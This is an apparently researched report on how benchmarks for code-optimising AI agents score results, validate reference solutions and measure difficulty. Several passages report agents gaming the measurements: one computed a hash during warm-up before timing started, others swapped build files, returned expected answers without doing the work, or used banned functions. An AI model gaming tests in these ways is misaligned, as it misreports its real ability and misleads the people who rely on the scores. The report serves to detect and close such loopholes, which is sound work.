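SWE-fficiency also uses the harmonic mean, but across tasks. Suppose Agent A matches the expert on nine of ten tasks. On the tenth, the expert made the program 100 times as fast and Agent A's patch fails, so Agent A's ratio is 0.01. Agent B reaches 30% of the expert's speed-up on all ten.

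| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed under GSO's rule | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Harmonic mean of the ratios | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Agent A's nine good results each contribute 1 to the sum of reciprocals, while its failure contributes 100. The harmonic mean is 10 / 109, or about 0.092, and the failure makes up 92% of the sum. If Agent A doubled its speed on the other nine tasks, its score would only rise to 0.096.

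This average makes sense if someone has to run all ten programs. Suppose the expert's version of each program takes one second. Running all ten then takes 10 seconds with the expert's versions, 109 seconds with Agent A's and 33 seconds with Agent B's. The harmonic mean is the expert's total time divided by the agent's, so it gives the higher score to Agent B, whose versions finish sooner. It makes less sense for a benchmark whose tasks come from unrelated projects, since nobody runs them all one after another.

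SWE-fficiency limits how much one failure can lower the score by treating any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001, but this floor is very low. Expert speed-ups reach 249,000-fold, so a failed patch can easily fall to the floor. One such failure adds 1,000 to the sum of reciprocals, about twice as much as matching the expert on all 498 tasks. An agent that matched the expert on the other 497 would score 0.33, and even with unlimited speed on those tasks it would score below 0.5.

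### What the audit found on the leaderboards

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, the audit that replayed the expert patches, also calculated how much each task contributed to the sum of reciprocals for eight SWE-fficiency submissions. The worst ten tasks, about 2% of the benchmark, accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum, depending on the submission.

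The submission using Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest score of the eight, 0.225. One task, with a ratio of 0.00134, accounts for 33.6% of the weight in that score. If the model had matched the expert on that task, its score would have risen to about 0.34. SWE-fficiency allows one attempt per task, so all of that weight depends on how a single attempt turned out. The paper reports that repeated measurements change the scores by less than 0.5%, but these measurements only re-time finished patches, and a new attempt by the agent could produce a very different patch.

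The model's median ratio was 0.986, and it beat the expert on 212 of the 498 tasks, so it would also be wrong to infer from its score of 0.225 that it usually falls far short of the experts.

The eight submissions also appear on GSO's leaderboard. They form 28 pairs, and the two official rankings order nine of those pairs differently. To test how much the penalty for failures matters, the auditors recalculated the SWE-fficiency scores with the floor raised from 0.001 to 0.5. The table gives each submission's score, with its rank in brackets.

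| Model | GSO, % passed | SWE-fficiency, official | SWE-fficiency, floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2 (1) | 0.155 (3) | 0.952 (1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5 (2) | 0.148 (4) | 0.944 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5 (3) | 0.225 (1) | 0.904 (3) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6 (4) | 0.102 (7) | 0.888 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7 (5) | 0.116 (5) | 0.767 (7) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8 (6) | 0.106 (6) | 0.818 (6) |
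| GPT-5 | 6.9 (7) | 0.157 (2) | 0.867 (5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 (8) | 0.031 (8) | 0.613 (8) |

Raising the floor changes six of the eight ranks and reduces the number of disagreements with GSO's ranking from nine to three. This suggests that much of the original disagreement came from a few severe failures rather than from broad differences in how the models handled the two sets of tasks.

The auditors also applied a GSO-style pass mark to the SWE-fficiency results, which reduced the disagreements with GSO's official ranking to six. When they applied SWE-fficiency's average to the GSO results, the ranking disagreed with SWE-fficiency's official one in 11 pairs. The scoring rule therefore can't fully explain the disagreements, and the auditors accept that the tasks and the patches matter too. Some of the differences between models are also tiny, such as the one-task gap between GPT-5.2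 and Claude Opus 4.5 on GSO.

The auditors don't propose 0.5 as the right floor. It would guarantee at least 0.5 to a submission whose patches all failed, and it would give the same score to a patch with half the expert's speed-up and one with a hundredth of it. A designer who cares about occasional disasters might reasonably prefer the original rule, but should state how much one failure can lower the overall score and publish the median ratio next to the average.

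### Comparing models by wins

AutoLab's average doesn't have this weakness, because clipping keeps every task's score between 0 and 1 and each task counts for 1/36 of the total. It still depends on the margins and on the mixture of scales. Xu and colleagues therefore also publish Dominance, which compares every pair of models on every task. The model with the higher average over three runs gets a point, or each gets half a point if they tie. A model's Dominance is its share of the points it could have won.

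The two measures mostly agree, but Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro has a higher average score than Zhipu's GLM-5 (0.45 against 0.43) and a lower Dominance (0.53 against 0.57). MiMo's higher average comes mainly from the puzzles, where most tasks give a full point for matching the reference. GLM-5 is ahead on system optimisation and CUDA, where matching the reference earns half a point.

Under Dominance, a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 0.5, even though scores often vary by 0.1 or more between runs of the same model. A model's Dominance can also rise just because someone adds a weaker model to the comparison.

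Every scoring rule discards some information, so designers should publish the raw result of every run along with the score. The auditors could test other rules on GSO and SWE-fficiency because both benchmarks had released task-by-task results, but they had to leave out SWE-Perf because it had no comparable data. AutoLab's published anchors let a reader convert a single run's score back into a runtime or a perplexity if the score lies between 0 and 1. When a score is clipped, as in the three perfect runs on regex_engine, only the raw time would show how much faster the agent's code was than full marks required.

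## Testing whether a task is solvable, sound and hard

A task with a wide margin and a sensible scoring rule can still be unusable. The reference may work only on its author's computer, or a program that skips the work may get full marks. To find such faults, designers run the reference repeatedly, tell an agent to cheat, and watch other agents attempt the task honestly.

### AutoLab's four acceptance criteria

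Xu and colleagues accept a task only if it meets four criteria: solvability, measurement stability, validity and integrity. They revise or reject any task that fails one. Experts review each task, and an AI agent checks its format. The paper defines each criterion in one sentence and sets no numerical limits, so the table lists the checks that the definitions imply.

| Criterion | What to run | What rejects the task | Role of the reference |
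|---|---|---|---|
| Solvability | The reference, several times, on the intended hardware and within the budget | A run that misses the target score | It shows that the target is reachable |
| Measurement stability | The reference again, to see how much its result varies | Variation large enough to explain differences between agents' scores | It supplies the repeated measurements |
| Validity | Submissions of known quality, including wrong ones | A worse program that gets a better score | It should score well above the baseline |
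| Integrity | An agent with orders to cheat | A score without a real improvement | It must stay out of the agent's reach |

The solvability check is more demanding for model development tasks than for systems tasks. In scaling_law, training the reference model must fit into the 12 hours the agent gets. The finished reference for a systems task runs in about a second at most, so the check mainly confirms that the recorded runtime is right.

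A few successful runs are weak evidence that a reference solution is reliable. A solution that fails 20% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about half the time, but ten times in a row only about 10% of the time.

Published results can also show when a designer should rerun the reference. In sha256_throughput, the agent speeds up SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, or hash. Four of the eleven models in AutoLab's main comparison tie for the best score, 0.46, which corresponds to about 188 milliseconds, while the reference takes 150. The expert may have found a trick that all the models missed, or the reference may no longer reach 150 milliseconds on that machine, and rerunning it would show which.

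It is harder to get stable measurements when a task involves training. Ivan Bercovich, a reviewer for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, gives an example in his guideline for task authors, *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026). He was never satisfied with the test for a task he wrote, in which the agent trains word2vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers. In a good model, taking "queen", subtracting "woman" and adding "man" gives something close to "king". Over 25 runs, "king" was always among the 75 nearest words, but its rank varied from 1 to 40. A pass mark at rank 75 would therefore pass every run, but with a pass mark at rank 10, passing would depend partly on luck.

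An evaluation can be invalid even when nobody is trying to cheat. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that KernelBench's tests of GPU code change the numbers in each input but never its shape or memory layout, so a kernel that works for only one shape can pass. They estimate that this inflates the share of kernels counted as correct by 31 percentage points.

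The simplest validity test is to submit an empty answer. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The verifier counts these tasks as solved if the booking records stay the same. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty answers passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For a performance task, the equivalent test is to submit the unchanged baseline, which should score zero.

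### What the reference solution may assume

Zhu and colleagues set out the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of requirements for agent benchmarks. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in the tasks and seven had flaws in how they judged success. One item recommends an "oracle solver", a program that completes the task without human help. Running it shows that the task works as set up, and the designer can run it again whenever the software changes. AutoLab's reference solutions can serve as oracle solvers.

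The checklist also requires designers to keep the correct answers away from the agent. KernelBench left correct outputs in GPU memory, where a kernel could read them instead of computing its own. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its test files in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

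Bercovich also requires the reference solution to solve the task as an agent would, without inside knowledge, and a working solver can still fail this requirement. If the task is to repair something, the reference should first run the commands that reveal the fault. A script that goes straight to the repair may depend on facts that only the task's author knows. In one of his examples, a task about processing invoices with typing errors, the author's method catches the errors the author invented but would miss others that the author could just as easily have chosen.

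In a performance task, the hidden knowledge is often about the inputs. AutoLab's levenshtein_distance reference packs a row of its table into one 64-bit number, which works because no string in the task is longer than 64 letters. An agent can safely do the same only if the instruction or the starting code gives that limit. Otherwise, a careful agent would write slower code that also handles longer strings, and it would score lower partly because it wasn't told the limit. A reviewer can check for this by listing every fact the reference relies on and looking for each one in the material the agent gets.

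### Gains that come from the measurement

A verifier usually can't detect how a program produced its output, so an agent can get a better time without making the program faster. Li and colleagues report that, on the SHA-256 task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a program that computed the hash during the warm-up, before the timer started. The program stored the answer and returned it when the timed run began. The model's best score rose by 0.62 over its earlier attempts, although the hashing was no faster.

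*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and agent program on 12 tasks, each a working but slow C program. After the first round, the team investigated a few results that looked too good and found seven shortcuts. Some programs produced the answers the tests expected without doing the intended work. In one case, the agent had substituted a different build file, for an apparent 110-fold speed-up. The largest recorded speed-up from a shortcut was 492.8-fold, compared with 23.5-fold in the verified results. The team discarded one of the seven results and repeated the other six under stricter rules, which produced speed-ups of 1.0-fold to 13.1-fold.

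Ordinary trial runs can miss these loopholes, because an agent making honest progress may never look for them. Xu and colleagues therefore run a separate agent instructed to find shortcuts, and fix or remove any task it can solve without a real improvement. Bercovich recommends a "please hack" version of each task, in which the agent also sees how the tests work. He cites an audit of five public benchmarks for terminal agents, which found that agents could cheat on more than 15% of the tasks.

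It isn't always obvious what counts as cheating, because engineers often tune a program for the data it will handle, and a designer may want agents to do the same. Cui and colleagues propose replacing the test data with equivalent data and checking whether the program is still fast. A better sorting routine would still be fast on the new data, while a stored answer would be wrong or useless. A result far ahead of the reference is also worth investigating, but a designer can't reject it automatically, because agents sometimes beat the expert without cheating.

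One round of adversarial testing isn't enough. Li and colleagues examined 252 solutions, taking the best of three from each of seven models on each of AutoLab's 36 tasks. Sixteen used shortcuts specific to the evaluation, even though the tasks had passed AutoLab's checks. Half of these came from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The count is approximate, because a language model sorted the solutions and the team manually reviewed only those it labelled as novel. But it suggests that designers should repeat adversarial testing whenever a stronger model appears.

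### Does a wide margin make a task hard?

A task can pass all four of AutoLab's criteria and still be too easy to separate strong agents from weak ones. The task's margin is not enough to tell whether this is so, as hash_join and regex_engine showed. The table adds five more tasks to that comparison. For each task, it lists the number of models whose average over three runs was above the reference's score, and the mean of the eleven models' averages.

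| Task | Margin | Models above the reference | Mean score | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hash_join | 500 | 11 of 11 | 0.66 | A hash table |
| radix_sort | 13 | 9 | 0.59 | A well-tuned radix sort |
| sstable_compaction_rs | 2.4 | 7 | 0.53 | An efficient merge of sorted files |
| levenshtein_distance | 6.7 | 3 | 0.27 | Gene Myers's algorithm |
| regex_engine | 4.1 | 1 | 0.21 | A fast text-search engine, written from scratch |
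| bvh_raytracer | 127 | 0 | 0.30 | A tree of boxes around the objects in a scene |
| msm_pippenger_bls12_381_cuda | 9.0 | 0 | 0.06 | Pippenger's method, with arithmetic on 384-bit numbers |

Counting the models above the reference is a fairer comparison than using the logarithmic score, because the score rises less with each doubling of speed when the margin is wide. Across all 15 system-optimisation tasks, the rank correlation between the margin and this count is about 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

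Much of the contrast between hash_join and regex_engine comes from how well known the technique is. Comparing each of hash_join's 20,000 rows with each of the 5 million others would take 100 billion comparisons. A hash table finds a row by its key in roughly one step, so the program needs only about 5 million lookups. If the baseline compares every pair, using a hash table accounts for nearly all of the 500-fold margin, and this technique is in any database textbook and takes little code.

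The theory behind regex_engine is also old. A program can turn a search pattern into a state machine that reads each character once. But the agent has to write the engine in Rust without outside libraries, and the engine must still find the right matches. The baseline is only about four times slower than the expert's version, so probably no single change brings an enormous gain. Six of the eleven models averaged 0.08 or less, and a score of 0.08 corresponds to a program only about 1.25 times as fast as the baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1.00, so the task was solvable but hard for most models.

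On levenshtein_distance, five models averaged between 0.47 and 0.58, close to the reference's 0.5, and the other six averaged 0.12 or less. We would expect this split if one specialised technique decided the result. The higher group probably used Myers's algorithm or something similar, although we would need to see their code to confirm this.

Agents seem to rely mostly on known methods. Li and colleagues classified 111 of their 252 solutions as combinations of several established techniques, and only three as novel approaches. But knowing the technique isn't always enough. The msm_pippenger task, a calculation used in cryptography, has the method in its name, yet no model averaged above 0.21. The agent still has to write the arithmetic for very large numbers, partly in low-level GPU instructions, and a small mistake makes the answer wrong.

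Xu and colleagues' difficulty tiers also depend on how well known the technique is, but they predict difficulty little better than the margin does. The eight system-optimisation tasks in the lower tier have a mean score of 0.43, and the seven in the higher tier have a mean of 0.41. A task is likely to be easy when a familiar idea brings most of the gain and needs little code, but neither the margin nor the tier captures both conditions.

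### Watching agents attempt the task

The most direct way to measure difficulty is a pilot run, in which agents try the task before it enters the benchmark. The score alone doesn't show whether an agent failed because the problem was hard or because the task was unfair. To find out, Bercovich recommends running an agent five times and reading the logs of its failed attempts to see what they have in common.

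He distinguishes conceptual difficulty, such as finding the right approach, from what he calls clerical difficulty. An agent that writes a dollar sign where the verifier expects a plain number has made a clerical error, which is weak evidence about its engineering ability. Some failures come from the agent's tools. GPT-5 sometimes opened the text editor nano, couldn't operate it and got stuck.

Xu and colleagues read the logs of all 302 runs that scored zero, about a quarter of the runs in their main comparison. Some agents ran out of time, some submitted programs that failed or didn't improve on the baseline, and others broke the task's rules. Half of the rule violations happened in one task, ntt_butterfly_cuda, where some agents used a banned function for copying data. A designer who saw this in a pilot run should check whether the instruction states the rule clearly, though the agents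 may just have been careless.

The checklist also recommends looking into surprising results. A task that seems easy may be impossible if agents keep failing it, and there may be a shortcut if they succeed only on the hard tasks. Zhu and colleagues found a bug in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, because agents kept succeeding at one kind of attack. The agents could reach a server directly when they were supposed to make a website contact it. Closing this route reduced their success rates by 10%.

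On AutoLab's fft_rust task, Claude Opus 4.6, the best model overall, scored zero in all three runs, while the other ten models averaged between 0.35 and 0.57. The task is clearly solvable, so the zeros are more likely due to something specific to those three submissions, such as a broken rule or a failed correctness test. Without an explanation, we shouldn't conclude that the model is bad at Fourier transforms.

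### Adjusting tasks until they are hard enough

Cui and colleagues go further and use pilot runs to change the tasks. A language model first proposes more than 180 categories of optimisation problem and builds tasks from them by adding bottlenecks to open-source programs. A separate solver then writes a faster version of each program. This private reference shows that the task is feasible and gives a first estimate of the speed-up an agent must reach to pass.

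Next, a pilot agent attempts each task under the same conditions as the final evaluation. If it succeeds too easily, the language model makes the task harder. It can add bottlenecks, enlarge the program, raise the required speed-up or tighten the correctness rules, for example by requiring identical numerical output. The cycle repeats until the pilot agent passes about 45% of the time across the pool. This left about 28 tasks, from which a human expert chose 12. The expert also adjusted the required speed-ups to what seemed realistic.

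That last adjustment matters because the speed-ups alone don't show which tasks are hard. On the task about build settings, every valid result was between 1.09 and 1.28 times the baseline's speed, while on the graph-traversal task every result was at least 10.9 times. But 1.28 might be close to the limit for the first task, and 10.9 might be a weak result for the second. An expert can judge how good a result is for a given task better than an automatic loop that only checks whether the pilot agent passed.

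The 45% target also has a weakness, because it is an average over the pool. A pilot agent that always solved 45 tasks out of 100 and never solved the other 55 would meet it, even if none of the tasks separated strong agents from weak ones. A designer should therefore look at the pass rate for each task, which requires several attempts at each.

Some of the changes also make a task longer without making it more interesting. An added bottleneck may only give the agent one more familiar mistake to fix. Bercovich argues that making a task bigger doesn't make it better, and that real difficulty lies in finding and debugging an approach. Raising the required speed-up may also set a target that the reference can't reach, so the designer has to run the reference again to confirm that it still passes.

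### Measuring difficulty in human hours

Human working time measures a task's difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on which models exist. Under the latest Terminal-Bench rules, a task is generally too easy if an average undergraduate could solve it in less than a few days.

A speed-up is easier to interpret when we know how long a person would need to achieve it. In a task described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), each new model is given code that trains a small AI model and asked to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic, a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Claude Opus 4 averaged about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026.

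Without the human figure, we couldn't tell whether a threefold speed-up was impressive. On this task, a fourfold speed-up takes a skilled person most of a working day, while a programmer who knows databases could probably write a much faster hash_join program in an hour or two.

But the estimate covers only one level of performance, so we can't infer from it how long a person would need for a 52-fold speed-up. If every doubling took two to four hours, as the first two do on average, a person would need about 11 to 23 hours. The easy improvements usually come first, so later doublings probably take longer, and a person might never find some of them. The estimate also comes from the company whose models are being tested. A stronger estimate would come from having several people attempt the task independently, with the same tools and starting code as the agent, and recording their progress every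 hour.

Human hours are also an imperfect guide to what is hard for a model. Bercovich points out that a model can read and compare a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, while an interactive program that a person finds simple can stop a model completely. A designer needs both human times and pilot runs to learn how demanding the work is and how well current agents handle it.

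### The danger of keeping only what agents fail

Keeping only the tasks that the best current agent fails in pilot runs makes a benchmark look difficult, but it also raises the share of faulty tasks. Suppose 5 of 100 candidate tasks are impossible because of a mistake, and the agent solves 80% of the other 95. It fails all 5 faulty tasks and 19 sound ones. Keeping only these 24 raises the share of faulty tasks from 5% to 21%.

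Luck also affects which tasks remain. An agent that solves a task half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three attempts in a row. If the designer keeps the task because of those failures, the agent will probably do better the next time, which will look like progress even though the agent hasn't changed.

The filter also favours tasks that expose the pilot agent's weaknesses. If that agent later appears on the leaderboard, it is at a disadvantage against models with different weaknesses. Cui and colleagues keep the model that writes their tasks separate from the agents they evaluate, and designers could likewise keep the pilot agent out of the evaluation.

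A designer who filters by difficulty can limit the damage by rerunning the reference solution on every remaining task and having a person read the failed attempts. The designer can also include some tasks chosen before anyone sees the pilot results. If a new model improves much more on the filtered tasks than on these, part of its apparent progress probably comes from the filtering.

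## When the reference is not the best solution

Experts wrote AutoLab's reference solutions, but agents have already beaten most of those that measure speed. The reference scores 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. In the June 2026 results, at least one run scored higher than that on 12 of the 15 system-optimisation tasks and two of the four CUDA tasks. The published scores and anchors also show roughly how fast the best program was on each task. By our calculation:

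| Speed of the best run, relative to the reference | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Slower | bvh_raytracer (0.75), sha256_throughput (0.80), huffman_canonical_decode (0.89), z_order_range_scan (0.91), msm_pippenger (0.92) |
| 1 to 3 times as fast | levenshtein_distance (1.4), sstable_compaction_rs (1.8), ntt_butterfly (2.0), agent_tool_routing (2.6), icp_correspondence_step (3.0) |
| 3 to 7 times as fast | radix_sort (3.1), flash_attention (5.9), fft_rust (6.3), gaussian_blur (6.4), aes128_ctr (6.7) |
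| Full marks, so only a minimum is known | regex_engine (4.1), concurrent_kv_wal (8.6), bm25_search_go (70), hash_join (500) |

Even on the five tasks where no run beat the reference, the best run reached at least three-quarters of the reference's speed. The two largest figures need checking. To get full marks on bm25_search_go, a program has to answer all its search queries in 0.43 milliseconds, compared with 30 milliseconds for the expert's solution, and the program that did this may have stored answers. But the count of 12 doesn't depend on these runs, because most models averaged above the reference on both tasks.

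Agents did less well against the model-development references, reaching the expert's level on only two of the seven tasks, multilingual_ocr and scaling_law. They matched or beat the listed solution on nine of the ten puzzles. One of those nine listed solutions is a sorting network for 16 inputs with 60 comparators. It is the smallest known, and Xu and colleagues call it optimal, but nobody has proved that a smaller one is impossible.

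Merged patches have been no harder to beat than AutoLab's references. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, the audit that replayed expert patches on several machines, also compared ten public agent submissions with the expert patch on each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose patches passed every replay. At least one submission matched or beat the expert on 384 tasks, or 85%. On 65 of the other 66, at least one submission sped up the original code, but none matched the expert. The auditors suggest that future benchmarks may need stronger references to keep separating good agents from weaker ones.

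### Many attempts against one

These counts compare the best of many attempts with a single human solution. If agents were as good as the expert, each of the eleven solutions to a task would be equally likely to be the fastest, and the best of ten submissions would beat the expert's patch ten times in eleven, or 91% of the time. The audit's figure is slightly lower, at 85%. In AutoLab, eleven models had three runs each, so the best of 33 runs would beat an equally good expert 97% of the time. The actual figure for the systems and CUDA tasks is 14 out of 19, or 74%.

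We can't conclude that the agents are worse than the experts, because similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so 33 runs provide less evidence than 33 independent attempts would. The counts alone don't show that the agents are better either.

Average scores give a fairer comparison. In AutoLab's main comparison, the model's average over three runs was above the reference in 67 of the 165 pairings of a model with a system-optimisation task, or 41%. Claude Opus 4.6 managed this on 11 of the 15 tasks. On SWE-fficiency, where the reference is an expert's merged patch, Claude Opus 4.5 beat the expert on 43% of tasks with one attempt at each, although it may have seen some of those patches in training. Strong agents therefore often beat the reference, but the typical model in June still lost to it more often than it won.

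### Agents against four kinds of expert code

The same agent can look far better or far worse than a human expert, depending on whose code it has to beat. *KERNELSHIFT* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 99 kernels for processors designed by Arm. A kernel here is a short routine that does the heavy computation in a program. The agent starts from simple loop-based C++ code and can make up to 40 calls to compile, time and inspect its program on the target chip. Its score is the expert's runtime divided by its own, averaged over inputs of several sizes. A score above 1 means the agent's code beat the expert's, and the score has no upper limit.

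The expert code comes from four sources. ncnn is a general library for running vision models, and llama.cpp is a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. SIMD Loops is Arm's collection of example routines, and KleidiAI is a set of routines that Arm's engineers tuned by hand for AI work. The table shows how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did on one server chip, first with the tools and then without them.

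| Source of the expert code | Kernels | Average speed relative to the expert | Kernels on which the agent won | Average speed without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ncnn | 23 | 2.57 | 96% | 0.58 |
| llama.cpp | 26 | 1.78 | 73% | 0.32 |
| SIMD Loops | 24 | 1.56 | 96% | 0.85 |
| KleidiAI | 6 | 0.70 | 33% | 0.15 |

Other models did slightly better on the first two sources, with best averages of 2.74 on ncnn and 1.95 on llama.cpp, but none matched KleidiAI on average. Huang and colleagues attribute the wins to headroom in the general-purpose libraries.

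That interpretation seems right, but it doesn't imply that poor programmers wrote the libraries. A library has to work for many models and stay easy to maintain, while the agent's routine only has to handle one configuration. KleidiAI was written to get as much speed as possible from Arm's chips, and the agent lost to it on four of six kernels. Six kernels are a small sample, but the gap between 2.57 and 0.70 is too large to ignore.

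Some of the agents' advantage could also have come from access to SVE, a newer set of Arm instructions than the Neon set that the ncnn code uses. But access to newer instructions doesn't guarantee a faster program. In a separate test on 32 kernels, a smaller OpenAI model averaged 1.11 times the expert's speed with Neon alone and 0.95 times with SVE added. The agents were far slower than the experts on SME2, a still newer extension that requires a different way of programming.

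Agent-written kernels also sped up a complete program, llama.cpp, which processed prompts for two language models 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as with its existing fast code.

### Newer models on AutoLab's tasks

In the August 2026 study, Li and colleagues ran seven mostly newer models on all 36 AutoLab tasks, three times each. The models' average scores ranged from 0.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 0.74 for Claude Opus 4.7. An agent that exactly matched every listed reference would score 0.70, so Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher overall. The table compares Opus 4.7 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was tested in both studies.

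| Category | Matching every reference | Claude Opus 4.7, August | Gemini 3.1 Pro, August | Gemini 3.1 Pro, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System optimisation | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| CUDA | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Puzzle and challenge | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Model development | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| All 36 tasks | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Gemini's score rose by 0.15 between the two studies, although the model version did not change. The most likely cause is a change in the harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. Xu and colleagues used terminus-2, while Li and colleagues used Claude Code and also told agents to keep working until their time ran out. The hardware may also have differed, which matters because AutoLab's runtimes are calibrated for particular machines.

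Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 0.06 higher than Opus 4.6 did in June. The change in set-up may have added more than that, so the two scores don't show that the newer model is better.

Xu and colleagues had already found that the harness can determine whether an agent reaches the reference. They ran Kimi K2.6 on the 25 system-optimisation and puzzle tasks with different harnesses. It averaged 0.21 with a lightweight harness and 0.64 with one whose instructions were to keep optimising and not to submit the first working version. Matching every reference on those tasks would score about 0.65, so changing the harness took the model from far below the experts to almost level with them. The second harness also cost about five times as much per run, at $2.05 compared with $0.40.

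### AIM and the surviving references

A more elaborate harness has since beaten one of the references that no run had beaten in June. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a written list of possible approaches to a task. It groups related ideas, ranks them by the results so far and sends the most promising ones to several agents working in parallel. Another component reads the finished code and discards results that exploit the scoring program. The team tested the system on ten AutoLab tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its scores can be compared with that model's June averages. On the eight tasks below, the reference scores 0.50.

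| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, June | Gemini 3.1 Pro within AIM |
|---|---|---|
| flash_attention | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| radix_sort | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| fft_rust | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| aes128_ctr | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| z_order_range_scan | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| ntt_butterfly_cuda | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| icp_correspondence_step_cuda | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| huffman_canonical_decode_cuda | 0.38 | 0.43 |

In z_order_range_scan, the agent must count the points inside many rectangles. The best of the 33 runs in June fell just short of the reference. AIM averaged 0.52, which means its programs were about 1.2 times as fast as the expert's. That lead is only about two standard errors over three runs, but four of the other nine search methods in the same comparison also averaged slightly above 0.50, so this model could probably have matched the expert's solution from the start.

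The change on ntt_butterfly_cuda is larger still. All three of Gemini's runs scored zero in June, while AIM's programs were on average about twice as fast as the expert's. Part of the earlier failure may have had little to do with speed, since this was the task where several agents broke the rules by using a banned function.

For the system-optimisation tasks, Choi and colleagues gave their agents six hours and up to 300 test runs, whereas AutoLab allows two hours for flash_attention. The extra time doesn't fully explain the results, because AIM passed the final scores of all the competing methods on flash_attention within one to two hours. But the reference's author and the agents still faced different limits.

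On the two model-development tasks, AIM averaged 0.62, well short of the 1.00 that matching the expert would earn.

### Do agents win with new ideas?

One explanation for these results is that agents combine well-known techniques that the reference's author didn't have time to try. The study by Li and colleagues supports this. They found only three novel approaches among the 252 best solutions, and none was for a systems or CUDA task, where agents beat the references most often.

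In fredkin_sort_network, the agent builds a sorting circuit from reversible logic gates. GLM-5.2 found a way to compare two values without any extra wires for temporary results. Kimi K2.7 Code approached video prediction by estimating how the pixels move, shifting the previous frame accordingly and correcting the errors. In resnet_bit_flip, LongCat-2.0 found a few bits that disrupt the whole classifier because they sit in a layer that rescales the signal passing through it. According to Li and colleagues, all three solutions used familiar components, and the novelty was in applying them to these tasks.

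The count may be too low because the team checked only the solutions that a language model had labelled as novel.

In agent_tool_routing, an agent beat the reference by using an established technique. The task is to speed up a program that picks suitable tools for a user's request. Li and colleagues built a harness that regularly prompted the agent to check whether its progress had stalled. After one such prompt, the agent stopped refining its Python code and rewrote the program in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. By our calculation, the program went from 0.6 to 2.3 times the reference's speed.

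C is usually much faster than Python, so this is not a new finding. The agent also may not have beaten the expert on equal terms, because Xu and colleagues describe the task as one for Python and its standard library.

Known techniques probably explain only part of this, and patient measurement explains the rest. In KernelShift, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 2.57 times the speed of the ncnn code when it could test and revise its work, but only 0.58 times without tools, even though it could draw on the same knowledge of programming. Li and colleagues report something similar on flash_attention, where they restarted Gemini 3.1 Pro halfway through a run with its code but without its notes or memory. The restarted agent reached the same general plan but couldn't recover the detailed settings that had made the program fast.

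None of these studies compares the agents' code with the reference code line by line, so we can't say which techniques a reference's author missed, or whether the agents used the same techniques and tuned them better.

### What clipping hides

AutoLab caps scores at 1, so on a task with a linear score it can't measure any progress agents make beyond the reference. This limited which tasks Li and colleagues could use to test whether notes from one task helped agents on another. They set aside four tasks as sources for the notes and needed others on which every model could still improve. They excluded any task on which some model already averaged 0.95 or more, which left 19 of the 32 candidates.

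The type of score largely determined which tasks were lost. Of the 14 candidates with linear scores, 11 were too close to the top. Of the 18 with logarithmic scores, only regex_engine and bm25_search_go were. On a linear scale, a score of 0.95 means the agent has almost caught up with the expert. On the logarithmic scale for flash_attention, it means the agent's program is about six times as fast as the expert's.

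The puzzles were affected most, with eight of nine candidates excluded. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.85 on the puzzles in June, and Opus 4.7 averaged the same in August. Opus 4.7 may be no better at them, or it may have found better solutions to puzzles where the score was already at its maximum.

In vliw_scheduler, one of these tasks, the agent arranges 3,000 operations for a simple processor that can start three per cycle. No schedule can therefore take fewer than 1,000 cycles, and the reference takes 1,300. An agent that came close to 1,000 would use almost a quarter fewer cycles than the expert's solution, but it would get the same score of 1.00 as an agent that merely copied that solution. In June, four of the eleven models had a best score of 1.00 on this task.

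### Above which human?

In AutoLab, a score above the reference means that a program beat one contributor's solution, which took an unpublished number of hours. People may take such a score to mean that AI has surpassed human experts, but the choice of expert matters a lot. In KernelShift, the same system would count as superhuman against ncnn and below human level against KleidiAI.

A calculation by Choi and colleagues helps to explain why one person's solution is often beatable. Suppose a task has K possible approaches, of which G lead to a nearly optimal result, and someone tries C of them. If the choice is random, the chance of finding at least one good approach is

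P = 1 − (K − G choose C) / (K choose C)

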